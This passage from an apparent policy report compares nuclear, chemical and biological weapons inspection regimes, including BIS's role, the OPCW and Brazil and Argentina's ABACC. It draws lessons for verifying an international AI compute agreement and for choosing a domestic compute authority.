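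The visit follows the Code of Federal Regulations' *Scope and conduct of complementary access*. It starts with a briefing of no more than an hour, in which the company explains its safety and security rules and can propose a plan for answering the inspectors' question. For the zirconium tubes, the inspectors would probably want to see the production line and the production and shipping records. They would not normally see prices, finances, personnel files, patents or unreported research data. The leader of the host team can give access to these only after deciding that the visit requires it.

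The host team can also use managed access, a set of rules that lets inspectors answer their question while the host shields sensitive items. Staff might clear papers from desks, cover machines or log off computers. They might also restrict what the inspectors' instruments can record, or let only one inspector into a room. Suppose a secret coating process stands next to the tube line. The company could screen it off and let the inspectors count finished tubes at the far end. If the screen prevents the inspectors from settling the question, the host team must make "every reasonable effort" to find another way.

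The inspectors may communicate freely with IAEA headquarters, but they need the host team's consent to take away or transmit any document, photograph or sample. The IAEA then has 60 days to tell the United States what its inspectors did, and it must report any findings within 30 days of reaching them. BIS passes the results to the company where practicable.

The NRC hosts visits to the sites it licenses. The procedure is much the same, and inspectors can see about the same things.

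### Who decides what inspectors may see

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the leader of the US host team decides whether the protocol permits what the IAEA asks to do during a visit, whether that is entering a room, examining an item or taking a measurement. The leader consults the company first, but the company has no veto.

Military technology has further protection. The State Department controls it under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), and inspectors may not have access to it without prior US government authorisation. The company must identify any such technology to the host team as soon as practicable after BIS announces the visit. A firm that makes both reactor parts and missile parts could struggle to do this with 24 hours' notice. A cloud company with defence customers would also have to identify such technology in its data centres, and would be wise to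 do so before any inspection.

The national security exclusion goes further than either of these controls because it can keep inspectors out of a place entirely. A federal agency decides whether to use it, guided by principles the government has developed for such decisions. If the United States cannot let inspectors into a location, BIS may offer them an adjacent one or look for another way to answer their question. A reading taken at a fence may be enough to detect enriched uranium, but it would be much less useful for finding out what a data centre is training.

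These limits come from Congress, the protocol and the government as a whole, and the NRC has to apply them too. Part 75 does not cover locations that the government associates with national security, and US personnel must accompany IAEA inspectors wherever they go under the protocol. A new regulator that took over BIS's job would face the same limits unless Congress and the other agencies agreed to relax them.

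### How often the IAEA has visited

The IAEA inspected three research reactors and a power reactor in the United States as early as 1962 to test its procedures. The table covers the period after the voluntary offer took effect.

| Arrangement | What the United States offers or declares | What the IAEA has done | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary offer, with inspections | Almost 300 eligible plants | 209 inspections at 14 plants from 1981 to 1990; more than 600 at five Department of Energy sites between 1994 and about 2017 | White-Horton and Lane; United States |
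| Voluntary offer, accounting reports only | Four plants with NRC licences as of December 2020 | Receives the reports; visited one of the plants in 2014 and again in 2015 | NRC; White-Horton and Lane |
| Additional Protocol | More than 330 activities declared in 2012 | Made its first visits in 2010 | United States |

The IAEA has selected about 20 US plants for inspection since 1980, including 12 licensed by the NRC, according to the NRC's *IAEA Safeguards*. By December 2020 it was inspecting only one, a Department of Energy storage facility at Savannah River in South Carolina. The IAEA has generally chosen plants that trade internationally, that let it practise methods for use in other countries, or that the US government asked it to inspect. It has had little reason to look for cheating in a country that openly has nuclear weapons.

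White-Horton and Lane count the 2014 and 2015 visits to the Urenco enrichment plant in New Mexico as inspections. The NRC classes the plant as subject only to reporting, so the inspectors were probably checking its design information.

About three quarters of the inspections since 1981 took place at Department of Energy sites. In 1994 the department, which also runs the US nuclear weapons plants, began letting inspectors into stores of plutonium and highly enriched uranium that the country no longer needed for defence. One of the sites belonged to a company's naval fuel division in Virginia, where workers diluted 50 tonnes of highly enriched uranium in a project that ended in 2006. The most heavily inspected sites therefore held some of the country's most sensitive material. A department with a military mission could receive inspectors hundreds of times once the government had decided which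 material to show them.

There is much less evidence about how BIS handles visits. The US paper from 2013 gives neither the number of visits in 2010 nor the agencies that hosted them, and BIS expected no more than a few a year nationwide. Its procedures are detailed, and it could draw on more than seven years of hosting chemical weapons inspectors, but the nuclear case alone offers little evidence of how BIS behaves when inspectors want to see something that a company would rather hide. The evidence is better for BIS's standing role in collecting industry reports and delivering them to the IAEA every year.

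### What an AI agreement could take from this

BIS's work for the IAEA shows that an export-control agency can serve as a national counterpart, but not that BIS could simply forward the information it already holds about chips. Firms fill in the Additional Protocol forms under a statute written for that treaty, knowing that the contents may go to the IAEA, whereas firms that apply for export licences have not agreed to such sharing. An AI agreement would therefore need its own reporting law, whether BIS or a new compute authority collected the forms.

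The national security exclusion would be harder to copy in an AI agreement. It matters little to other countries in the nuclear case, because they already know that the United States has a weapons programme and do not rely on the IAEA to tell them how large it is. In an AI agreement between rivals, it would leave as large a gap as the model agreement's military exemption would. The exclusion also covers "locations or information associated with" national security activities, which is broad enough that it could describe an entire commercial data centre with one classified customer. The Virginia fuel plant suggests a narrower approach, since inspectors could work there without the government opening all of its naval fuel business. But classified computing jobs are harder to confine than uranium in a vault, because a cloud company can move them from one hall to another in minutes. The parties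 would need to fix in advance which chips were outside the agreement and how many there were. Otherwise the exempt share could grow without anyone outside the government knowing.

Choosing an existing agency would not necessarily save much time. The United States signed its Additional Protocol in June 1998. The Senate gave its consent in March 2004, Congress passed the implementing law in December 2006, and the president issued the necessary order in February 2008. BIS published draft rules in July 2008, received comments from one respondent and issued the final version at the end of October. Writing the rules took about three months of a process that lasted more than ten years. Worries about secrets caused some of the remaining delay. The Senate required the president to certify that sites with national security significance would have vulnerability assessments and counter-intelligence training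 within 180 days of ratification. A government that expected to sign an AI agreement could prepare its data centres in the same way beforehand.

The NRC knows the plants better than BIS does. In its account of its role in international safeguards, the NRC says it is the only federal agency that both oversees the types of commercial plant the IAEA inspects and has experience of hosting inspectors there. BIS learns about most of its nuclear firms from a short annual form. If an inspector verifying an AI agreement found 1,400 chips missing, a regulator that visited data centres throughout the year would know how many chips usually fail and where they go for repair, while BIS would have to start by asking the operator. This is a good reason to want a dedicated compute authority, even if BIS were willing to share all its records.

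## Chemical weapons inspections and the failed biological weapons protocol

BIS has much more practice with chemical plants than with nuclear firms. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which took effect in April 1997, bans chemical weapons and opens ordinary chemical companies to inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). It had 193 member states at the end of 2024, according to OPCW (2025). CWC inspection is in one respect a closer match for AI than nuclear accounting is. A chemical plant can make a weapon in the same vessels it uses for lawful products, so inspectors have to check what the equipment is doing as well as what is in storage.

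### The duty to have a National Authority

Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires every member to designate or establish a National Authority as its contact point for the OPCW and other members. Each member must also pass laws that prohibit people and companies from doing what the convention prohibits governments from doing.

Each state decides how to set up its National Authority. According to the OPCW, a government can give the job to an existing department or create a new body, and the authority can do all the work itself or act as a liaison office for several departments. In a country with little chemical industry, one or two people in a ministry may be enough. India has a large industry, and according to a text on the legal database Indian Kanoon, its government has to collect data continuously, and to deadlines, from plants all over the country.

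The Chemical Weapons Convention has therefore operated for almost thirty years without requiring members to have a dedicated chemical regulator. Each member needs a known point of contact backed by national law, and can assign the technical work to whichever bodies have the expertise.

### State and BIS

In the United States, the State Department deals with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) deals with the companies. The *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* required the president to make the State Department the National Authority, working with a group that includes the Departments of Commerce, Defense and Energy and the attorney general.

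A 2025 filing by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the *Supporting Statement for Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration and Report Handbook and Forms*, describes how the United States handles declarations and inspections under the convention. Companies send their declarations to BIS, which checks and compiles them. BIS then passes them to the State Department, which forwards them to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. BIS also leads the team that hosts inspectors at private plants, while the Departments of Defense and Energy handle inspections at their own sites.

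An AI agreement could divide the work the same way, with foreign governments dealing with diplomats, who would rely on whichever agency knew the data centres. An export-control agency would also bring a penalty that a new regulator might lack, because the 1998 act lets the president revoke the export privileges of anyone who violates the chemical weapons ban.

BIS could not build the declarations from reports companies already filed. Its filing cites two government studies that found these reports were not detailed enough. Environmental rules, for example, covered different chemicals and applied only to manufacturers, while the convention also covers companies that process or consume chemicals. The Commerce Department issued new rules in December 1999, and the first American industry declarations reached the OPCW in March 2000, almost three years after the convention took effect.

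### What inspectors check, and how often they come

The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts the chemicals it lists by how directly they could serve as weapons. Most inspections take place at plants that make none of these chemicals, because there are many such plants and some could switch to making them.

| Class of chemical | Examples | Industry inspections worldwide in 2024 | What inspectors check at American plants |
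| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, mustard gas, ricin | 11 | No American company currently declares a production plant |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, arsenic trichloride | 42 | Full accounts for the three previous years and the current year to date |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 10 | Spot checks of production, maintenance and utility records |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | Most other carbon compounds | 137 | Spot checks, as for Schedule 3 |

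The first inspection of an American company took place in May 2000. BIS had hosted 67 inspections by February 2006 and held a ceremony to mark 100 industry inspections, apparently in 2008. Its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023* lists 14 inspections and 617 declarations and reports for that year. The 2025 filing uses a figure of 21 inspections a year. If the later pace held throughout, the total is now probably above 300, though BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* does not give a count. An average inspection costs the company about $12,000 and the government about $25,000.

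When the OPCW announces a routine inspection, the State Department must notify the company in writing within six hours, or as soon as possible after that. The company can refuse consent "for any reason or no reason". The government must then get an administrative warrant, which a judge has to issue if the plant is subject to inspection and the visit stays within the convention's limits. One limit is 20 routine inspections a year nationwide for Schedule 3 and unlisted chemicals. An FBI agent accompanies every inspection team.

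BIS's *Lessons learned from industry inspections* describes the visit from the company's side. After a briefing, inspectors normally take a "windshield tour" of the site. BIS advises companies to plan the route with the host team beforehand to avoid sensitive areas. At a Schedule 2 plant, the inspectors then work through a material balance much like the nuclear one, from the annual totals down to individual batches, and the company must explain any difference, such as one caused by residue left in drums. The records stay on site unless the company agrees otherwise.

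Inspectors also look for signs that a plant is making something it has not declared. BIS lists armed guards, blast protection, decontamination equipment and clinics prepared for nerve-agent injuries among the indicators. Many American plants have some of these for ordinary safety reasons, so none proves much by itself, and the company must explain them. An inspector in a data centre might similarly ask why a hall declared for serving customers had the network wiring of a large training cluster.

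The comparison with chemical inspections is weaker for past activity. Sampling a vessel may reveal traces of a chemical made there last month, but a chip keeps no comparable residue of the jobs it ran. An inspector who arrives after a job has finished may therefore find nothing unless the operator has kept trustworthy logs.

### How the treaty protects company secrets

The convention's Confidentiality Annex lets the OPCW ask only for the minimum information it needs. OPCW staff who handle confidential business information need security clearances, and member states can take further precautions during inspections. The annex also covers sensitive information related to national security, as India's authority notes in *Information About the Convention*.

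Congress added its own protections in the 1998 act, which exempts confidential business information from public records requests and sets a prison term of up to five years for officials who wrongly disclose it. The same rule applies to OPCW employees. A company that loses a trade secret through an inspection can sue the US government, which may not claim immunity. If the company presents a plausible initial case, the government has to disprove it. A foreign company that knowingly helped an inspector disclose the secret faces at least ten years of sanctions.

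Yet the section that keeps this information from the public also requires the government to give it to the OPCW in accordance with the convention. BIS can therefore treat a company's production figures as confidential and still send them abroad. A compute statute could make the same distinction between the public and international inspectors, whichever agency collected the data.

BIS tells companies that it aims to protect their confidential information as far as the law permits while demonstrating compliance. In 2008 it said that no loss of such information had been reported. BIS had an interest in saying so, and a company may never learn that a rival has its trade secrets. But the president must report to Congress each year on any companies that claim to have lost such secrets, so Congress would have had a way to learn of complaints.

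### The limits Congress put on inspectors

As it now appears in the U.S. Code, the 1998 act also lets the president deny a request to inspect "any facility in the United States" if he determines that the inspection "may pose a threat" to national security interests. The Congressional Research Service (2002) described this as a power to block challenge inspections, which one member state demands when it suspects another of cheating. The text would also cover routine inspections.

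Another provision bars sending inspection samples to laboratories outside the United States. If a company refuses a challenge inspection, the government also needs a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law. The accusing state's suspicion might rest on intelligence that it would never show to an American judge, so the inspection could fail even if the president wanted it to go ahead.

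According to the Congressional Research Service, supporters of the convention objected to the presidential refusal and the sample ban when the bill was in Congress. They argued that blocking a challenge inspection would violate a basic premise of the convention and that it would become less effective if other countries copied the idea. They had hoped to revise the bill in House-Senate negotiations, but Congress included it unamended in a large spending act.

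These limits reduce what other countries can conclude about the United States. If the president refused a visit, they could not tell whether the building held a lawful military secret or a violation. The sample ban would leave them dependent on laboratories in the country under suspicion. By contrast, when Ukraine gave the OPCW samples from a suspected chemical incident in 2024, two OPCW-designated laboratories analysed them and identified a riot control agent. A rival state would have good reason to want samples analysed in at least one designated laboratory outside the suspected country.

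These limits have not stopped routine inspections, which BIS has hosted every year or nearly every year. The limits matter most in a challenge inspection, and no member requested one in 2024. An AI agreement between rivals would need challenge inspections to work too. As with the nuclear exclusion, a compute authority would face the same limits as BIS.

### The protocol that the United States rejected

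The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) took effect in 1975 and bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological agents for non-peaceful purposes. It has no equivalent of the OPCW. Its members tried to negotiate a verification protocol, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001 and the effort failed.

BIS restated the American case against the draft protocol in its 2023 annual report. It said the draft would have put national security and confidential business information at risk without strengthening confidence that members were complying. It also said the draft would have narrowed what the convention could prohibit and removed effective barriers to proliferation, which in practice means export controls.

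Some specialists still want the kind of system that the failed protocol would have created. In CBW Magazine (2025), Malcolm Dando and Simon Whitby argue that any future strengthening of the BWC will have to include declarations, visits and inspections like those of the chemical convention, although they think this is unlikely to happen soon. They can answer most of the American objections by pointing to the chemical convention's record.

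Listing the agents that inspectors check could narrow a treaty's ban, because a government might claim that anything missing from the list is allowed. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this by defining the ban separately from the lists. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose, and the schedules only determine what companies declare and inspectors verify. An AI agreement could likewise require declarations above some number of chips without permitting everything below that number.

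The fear about export controls was presumably that members would demand freer trade in biological equipment in return for accepting inspections. But the United States has kept strict export controls on chemicals throughout its membership of the CWC. It still belongs to the Australia Group, whose 43 members coordinate export controls on chemical and biological goods, and in fiscal year 2023 BIS approved 4,036 licence applications for such goods and denied 14. When BWC members set up a new working group in December 2022, BIS still pressed for a process that would not undermine export controls.

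That episode suggests a more specific objection to BIS as an AI counterpart than the claim that it cannot share data. If China asked for access to advanced chips in return for admitting inspectors, BIS would be advising on whether to trade away controls it runs. That would be a reason to have someone else negotiate, but it would not disqualify BIS from collecting declarations afterwards.

The objection that inspections could expose company secrets is harder to dismiss. The record of chemical weapons inspections is reassuring, but biological samples can reveal more. A few stray cells of a production strain can give away much more than a drop of an industrial chemical, because a competitor can grow them into as much of the strain as it wants. AI model weights are more like the strain, because whoever copies them has the whole product.

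The strongest American argument was that the protocol would not have made anyone much more confident that countries were complying. The chemical convention's reporting thresholds for many industrial chemicals are 30 or 200 tonnes a year, and production on that scale needs a sizeable plant. But a laboratory can grow a dangerous biological agent from a tiny sample, so inspectors who find nothing wrong at a declared site learn little about what the country is doing elsewhere. A defender of the protocol can reply that visits would still make cheating harder and give other countries something to question. The present arrangement is weak. According to a report described in CBW Magazine, China files annual BWC reports but leaves out work on agents with military applications, and no inspectorate exists that could check whether this is true.

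### Why the same worries had different results

The choice of agency is unlikely to explain the difference, since BIS is the lead agency for industry compliance with both conventions. Company secrets do not fully explain it either, since chemical companies also had them and Congress found ways to protect them. The two decisions were made under different presidents, but it is hard to know how much that mattered.

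The expected benefit of inspections probably mattered more. Eight countries declared more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, and international inspectors could watch them being destroyed, so the risk of exposing secrets was treated as a legal problem to manage. The same risk became a reason to reject the biological weapons protocol, because its inspections were expected to reveal little.

Chemical companies also risked losing trade if their government stayed out of the CWC. According to the 2025 BIS filing, failing to meet the treaty's reporting duties could bring trade restrictions that would "effectively shut" American industry out of the international chemicals trade. Rejecting the biological protocol did not carry this risk, because the United States remained a member of the BWC.

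By this standard, a limit on the number of chips resembles the chemical case, because inspectors could establish something definite by counting them. A limit on what the chips may compute is closer to the biological case unless inspectors have reliable technical evidence of past use. Without it, governments would find it easier to refuse on grounds of secrecy. Members of an AI agreement could recreate the chemical convention's trade incentive by selling advanced chips only to one another. Export-control agencies would enforce that rule.

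### What is typical across treaties

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, compares 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015, using a database of arms control agreements kept by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. Bilateral treaties relied on the parties to inspect each other 95 per cent of the time and on an international institution 4.9 per cent of the time. Multilateral treaties relied on institutions 47.4 per cent of the time. The analysis came out of a two-day research event and the sample is small, so the exact percentages matter less than the gap between them.

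Institutional inspectors also used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, at eight or nine times the rate of states that inspected each other. All ten clauses that forbade interference with satellites and other national surveillance were in bilateral treaties.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new AI inspectorate modelled on the OPCW. It would continuously monitor power grids, chip exports and cloud services, and send inspectors when it found an anomaly. They want some anomalies to trigger an inspection automatically, because states have historically avoided accusing a country backed by a great power. No state would then have to make an accusation, but the host could still refuse the inspection. If Congress reused the language of its 1998 chemical weapons law, the president could deny the visit, and a judge might not accept an odd pattern of electricity use as probable cause.

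Their classification covers who inspects but not who receives the inspectors, although the first affects the second. BIS has spent 26 years escorting the staff of a neutral secretariat around chemical plants. Under a treaty between only the United States and China, the inspectors would more likely be officials of the other government. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 provides a precedent for this. American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years, and Soviet inspectors monitored a plant in Utah owned by a private company, Hercules.

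## Brazil and Argentina: rival nuclear authorities that inspect each other

Brazil and Argentina have inspected each other's nuclear plants since 1992. They competed for decades to be the leading power in South America, though they were never enemies on the scale of the United States and the Soviet Union. According to *“A verification cotton” between crystals* (2025), a history based on archives and interviews, Brazil's military ran secret nuclear projects from 1979 to 1990, including air force studies of nuclear explosives. In Argentina, a small group of military officers secretly pursued a plutonium explosive from 1975 to 1983.

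The two countries now inspect each other through a joint body, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). It is still the only two-country nuclear inspectorate in the world (Dunlap 2022, *ABACC to the future*).

### From reactor visits to a joint agency

The first visits were informal. In 1973 a Brazilian engineer toured Atucha, an Argentine nuclear power plant near Buenos Aires, and a group from Brazil's war college followed in 1974. The plant's director, Jorge Cosentino, told his guests that nuclear cooperation would help both countries answer accusations that they wanted a bomb. Brazil's foreign minister put the case to President Geisel in a memorandum, and Geisel wrote on it that cooperation would have to wait until the two countries had settled other matters. One of these was Itaipu, a huge dam Brazil was planning with Paraguay. Argentina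 feared the dam would leave too little water for its own project downstream.

In 1977 US congressman Paul Findley proposed that Brazil and Argentina renounce nuclear explosives and inspect each other. Argentina's foreign ministry liked the idea, but Brazilian officials dismissed it as one citizen's initiative.

The three countries on the river settled the dam dispute in 1979, and the military presidents of Brazil and Argentina signed a nuclear cooperation agreement the next year. When Argentina went to war with Britain over the Falkland Islands in 1982, Brazil stayed officially neutral but helped the Argentine navy with logistics. Elected civilians took over in Argentina in 1983, and Brazil's military gave up power in 1985.

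Argentina's new president, Raúl Alfonsín, proposed mutual inspections to Brazil that year. In November 1985 he and Brazil's president, José Sarney, set up a joint group on nuclear policy. The presidents visited Argentina's Pilcaniyeu enrichment plant in 1987 and Brazil's Iperó plant in 1988, both of which had begun as secret projects. Sarney still could not agree to formal inspections because his military resisted them.

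His successor, Fernando Collor, ended the secret programme. In September 1990 he went to an air force base in the Amazon and threw a spadeful of lime on the intended nuclear test site. That November he and Argentina's president, Carlos Menem, announced a common accounting system and reciprocal inspections, according to Nuclear Engineering International's list of the agreements.

Brazil and Argentina first planned for each country's nuclear commission to inspect the other's plants directly. Marco Marzo, who took part in the work and is now ABACC's secretary, recalled that the negotiators then realized that if a Brazilian official found uranium missing in Argentina, Brazil would in effect be accusing Argentina. The two governments therefore created ABACC to handle discrepancies. A Brazilian safeguards expert and former naval officer compared ABACC to cotton wool packed between two crystals.

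The two countries signed the agreement creating ABACC on 18 July 1991, and it took effect on 12 December. A four-party agreement between Brazil, Argentina, ABACC and the IAEA followed a day later and took effect in March 1994. Both countries had refused to join the NPT, which they considered discriminatory, and the four-party agreement let them accept full IAEA inspection without joining the treaty. They did join later in the 1990s, and letters reproduced in the IAEA's *INFCIRC/435/Mod.3* confirm that the four-party agreement satisfies the treaty's inspection requirement.

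### How ABACC works

Each country's nuclear authority keeps the national accounts, as an SSAC does elsewhere, but sends its reports to ABACC. ABACC's software checks the figures, updates the inventories and forwards the encrypted data to the IAEA, according to ENULA (2021). It also prepares the figures that inspectors will compare with a plant's own books on their next visit.

A four-member commission governs ABACC. Each country appoints one member from its foreign ministry and one from its nuclear authority. ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) lists a permanent staff of twelve officers, six from each country, and eleven support workers. The top two posts alternate between the countries every year. Dunlap put the budget at about $5 million a year, which the countries share equally.

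ABACC's inspectors have jobs in their own country's nuclear sector, and ABACC calls them in for particular missions rather than keeping them on its permanent staff. Each inspects only in the other country. In 2025, ABACC had 98 inspectors on its list and carried out 119 inspections at the 75 facilities it covers.

| In 2024 | Argentina | Brazil |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Facilities covered | 50 | 25 |
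| Inspections | 52 | 60 |
| Of which unannounced | 2 | 15 |
| Visits to check a plant's design | 39 | 22 |
| Inspector-days spent in the country | 156 | 387 |
| Inspectors the country supplied | 47 | 53 |

Brazil received more than twice as many inspector-days as Argentina, largely because one of its power plants was moving spent fuel into dry storage, which required inspectors on site almost continuously from April to September. Equal treatment under ABACC therefore means the same rules and an equal share of the posts, but not the same number of inspection days. An AI agreement would need a similar understanding if one side had far more data centres than the other.

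ABACC covers all nuclear material in all nuclear activities in both countries, including facilities in the Brazilian navy's submarine propulsion programme. The United States, by contrast, can use its national security exclusion to keep inspectors away from such work.

The IAEA and ABACC hold joint inspections and share equipment, including many of the 80 surveillance cameras in the two countries, but the IAEA reaches its own conclusions. Marzo recalled that IAEA inspectors at first doubted whether ABACC could do technical work, and that it took three years to convince them.

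Other countries had reason to want an outside check. When Brazil and Argentina first grew closer in the 1980s, observers in the United States and western Europe worried that the two might build a bomb together. Mutual inspection can show each rival what the other is doing, but it gives third countries little protection if the two collude. An AI agreement in which only two leading countries inspected each other would have the same weakness.

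ABACC believes that inspectors from the industry do a better job, and its officers told Dunlap that they know the plants they visit in more detail than IAEA inspectors do. The equivalent for AI would be to send engineers from one country's AI companies into the data centres of their foreign competitors. The knowledge that helped these engineers inspect a data centre would also help them recognise what was worth stealing. A government would probably insist on inspectors with no current ties to a competitor, which would mean losing some expertise.

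### The screened centrifuges at Resende

In 2004 Brazil was building a uranium enrichment plant at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro. Centrifuges in such a plant spin uranium gas to increase the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Reactor fuel needs only a few per cent uranium-235 and a bomb needs far more, but the same kind of centrifuge can enrich uranium for either.

When IAEA inspectors arrived that April, Brazil barred them from seeing many of the centrifuge components, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil Permits Greater IAEA Inspection*. The machines stood behind panels, and Brazil said it was protecting a commercial secret. An official told TerraDaily that magnets held the spinning part at both ends, with no physical attachment to an axle, and that he believed no other country had managed this.

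Brazil argued that inspectors could do their work by measuring what entered and left the plant. Suppose the plant receives 10,000 kilograms of natural uranium, of which 0.711 per cent is uranium-235. It produces 1,111 kilograms of fuel-grade uranium at 4 per cent and leaves 8,889 kilograms of waste at 0.3 per cent. The feed contains 71.1 kilograms of uranium-235, and the product and waste together contain 44.4 + 26.7 = 71.1 kilograms. If the operator had diverted a significant part of the product, the two totals would not match. Inspectors can check these amounts by weighing and sampling the material, without seeing the centrifuges.

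But the accounts would also balance if the operator brought in unrecorded uranium, enriched it and took it out through an extra pipe. To rule this out, inspectors need to see how the machines connect to one another and to the rest of the plant.

As a compromise, Brazil offered to expose the tubes and valves and screen off the rest (Los Angeles Times, 2004). Inspectors saw the pipes and valves in October, and IAEA technicians returned in mid-November. Brazil's science minister then said that the IAEA had verified the plant's design, while an IAEA spokeswoman said that the agency was still assessing how to inspect the plant (Los Angeles Times, *Brazil, IAEA Reportedly Reach Pact*). The IAEA soon accepted the arrangement, which ended the dispute (Arms Control Association, *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement*, 2005). Brazil inaugurated the plant on 6 May 2006 (Morrison, *Brazil’s Nuclear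 Ambitions, Past and Present*).

Some outsiders did not believe the commercial explanation. The Wisconsin Project's *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* argues that Brazil was more likely hiding where the design came from. It cites evidence that Brazil had help from several people, including Karl-Heinz Schaab, a German centrifuge expert whom Brazil arrested in 1996 and who was wanted in Germany for selling blueprints to Iraq. The Arms Control Association's *Brazil as Litmus Test* describes persistent rumours of a German or Pakistani design, although the science ministry insisted that the technology was entirely Brazilian. The panels made these rumours hard to disprove. But the IAEA's job was to establish where the uranium went, and Brazil could have accounted for all of it while hiding a stolen design.

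Goncalves, a Brazilian official whom TerraDaily also quoted, said that inspectors had accepted identical panels in front of the centrifuges at Aramar, Brazil's pilot enrichment plant. If he was right, Aramar and Resende had the same inspectors, type of data and national authority, so none of these explains why the dispute broke out in 2004.

The size of the plant probably made a difference. The Wisconsin Project notes that the unaccounted material was fairly small at the pilot plant but could be considerable at Resende. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of 0.2 per cent at enrichment plants, so a plant handling 10,000 kilograms could be off by 20 kilograms, and one handling 100,000 could be off by 200. The timing was also bad for Brazil, because the world had just learned that a network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had sold centrifuge technology to Iran and others. Governments planning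 AI inspections should expect that an arrangement that satisfies inspectors at a small data centre may not satisfy them at a very large one.

Resende also suggests that a specialist regulator would not eliminate disputes over secrecy. Brazil had a nuclear authority with long experience of inspections and had been under ABACC for twelve years, but it still hid its centrifuges, and the IAEA still insisted on seeing more for itself. The specialists could help find a compromise because the negotiation was about which parts of the plant an inspector needed to see.

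### Engineers or presidents?

People who worked at ABACC tend to credit the engineers. In 2014 Dunlap interviewed two of its directors, Orpet Peixoto of Brazil and Sonia Fernández Moreno of Argentina. Fernández said trust began among nuclear engineers and technicians and then spread to political leaders. From the mid-1980s a technical group met every month, alternating between the two countries, to design a common accounting system. Peixoto said the decision to create ABACC became possible only once the two national systems were compatible. An article in Nuclear Engineering International also gives a community of scientific experts a central role.

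The order of events suggests that politicians did more than engineers and scientists to bring about mutual inspection. The engineers were in touch in 1973 and had a plausible case for cooperation in 1974, but Geisel would not consider it until the dam dispute was over. Mutual inspection then made little progress until both countries had civilian governments, and it stalled again when Sarney could not overcome resistance from his military. The scientists drafting the accounting rules were surprised when Collor and Menem announced that they wanted a new organisation to apply them. Even ABACC's own history calls the importance of the political process "undeniable".

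Political rapprochement therefore probably came first and mattered most. The directors' account still helps explain why inspections followed so quickly. Technical staff wrote the common system in about a year, and Marzo recalled that the people involved already knew one another from a training course. ABACC was inspecting plants in 1992, less than two years after the presidents' announcement. If the two commissions' staff had not known one another and their records had been incompatible, the first inspection could have come much later, even with the same presidential decision.

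Outside pressure also gave the rivals a reason to cooperate. Foreign suppliers and governments distrusted their nuclear programmes, and mutual inspection offered a way to address that distrust without joining a treaty both countries disliked. The United States and China, which are still at the stage of talks about AI, face no comparable pressure from a stronger outside power.

The two nuclear commissions promoted nuclear energy as well as regulating it, so they were not the independent regulators that the IAEA now recommends. Argentina later gave regulation to a separate authority, and Brazil has more recently done the same. Petronotícias' *ANSN assina acordos com EUA e Rússia para ampliar cooperação* reports that Brazil's new regulator signed cooperation memoranda with its American and Russian counterparts in September 2026. Even without independence, it helped at the start that each commission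 knew its own plants and had a counterpart across the border doing the same job.

This is a modest argument for a compute authority, which could build up its accounts and meet its foreign counterpart for years before any leader was ready to sign an agreement. An export-control agency could keep the same accounts, but its staff would find it harder to hold friendly monthly meetings in the other country if the agency's main business with that country was denying it chips.

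## Proposals for a domestic compute authority tied to an international AI agency

Researchers who plan for an international AI agency usually leave most of the daily work to domestic regulators, but they say much less about which regulator should do it. Their plans also differ in how much of a country's data centres foreigners would see, and the domestic regulator has more to arrange when foreigners can see more.

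### Belfield: national rules first, inspections last

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes starting with national law and adding international checks in stages. He would regulate only "frontier" AI, the largest general-purpose models yet trained, which may threaten national security. At the time, a US executive order required developers to report their biggest training runs, but it is no longer in force, so his plan would now need a new basis in American law.

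Companies would at first notify the government of a large training run, and might later need a regulator's approval to start one. Auditors of the largest data centres would receive continuing, anonymised reports on chip use. Evidence for these reports could come from sending cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but not what it is computing. Regulators could later visit the data centres, check the chips for tampering and compare their findings with the usage reports.

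The international agency would write common standards, monitor compliance and help spread the benefits of AI. Belfield expects it to grow out of cooperation between AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models for dangerous capabilities. Its first checks would be mild, such as comparing companies' published policies with domestic rules and independent test results. Remote monitoring of chips would follow. Inspectors would come last and only to the largest clusters, where they might examine a random sample of chips or racks for signs of tampering with the remote monitoring. Belfield calls this a long-term goal and notes that the IAEA had existed for thirteen years before states agreed on INFCIRC/153, its model inspection agreement.

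In this design, domestic regulators and auditors would hold the detailed usage records. The country would have to adopt rules that met the common standard, let the agency check compliance remotely and, eventually, allow it into data centres. Belfield also wants a register that tracks each advanced chip from manufacture to disposal. He thinks it could start with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

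He expects the agency to consist of US allies, without China, because of the general hostility between the US and China, China's objections to US chip export controls, and American fears of Chinese espionage. The national counterpart he proposes would therefore deal mostly with inspectors from friendly countries, which is easier than receiving a rival's.

### Trager and colleagues: certify the country

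*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) takes civil aviation as one of its models. An international organisation sets safety standards, and each country's aviation authority applies them to airlines. The US Federal Aviation Administration also assesses whether other countries meet the standards, and can bar airlines from countries that don't.

Under one proposal, an International AI Organization would certify countries rather than companies. Member countries would refuse to import goods if any AI in the supply chain came from an uncertified country. They could also refuse to sell chips to uncertified countries.

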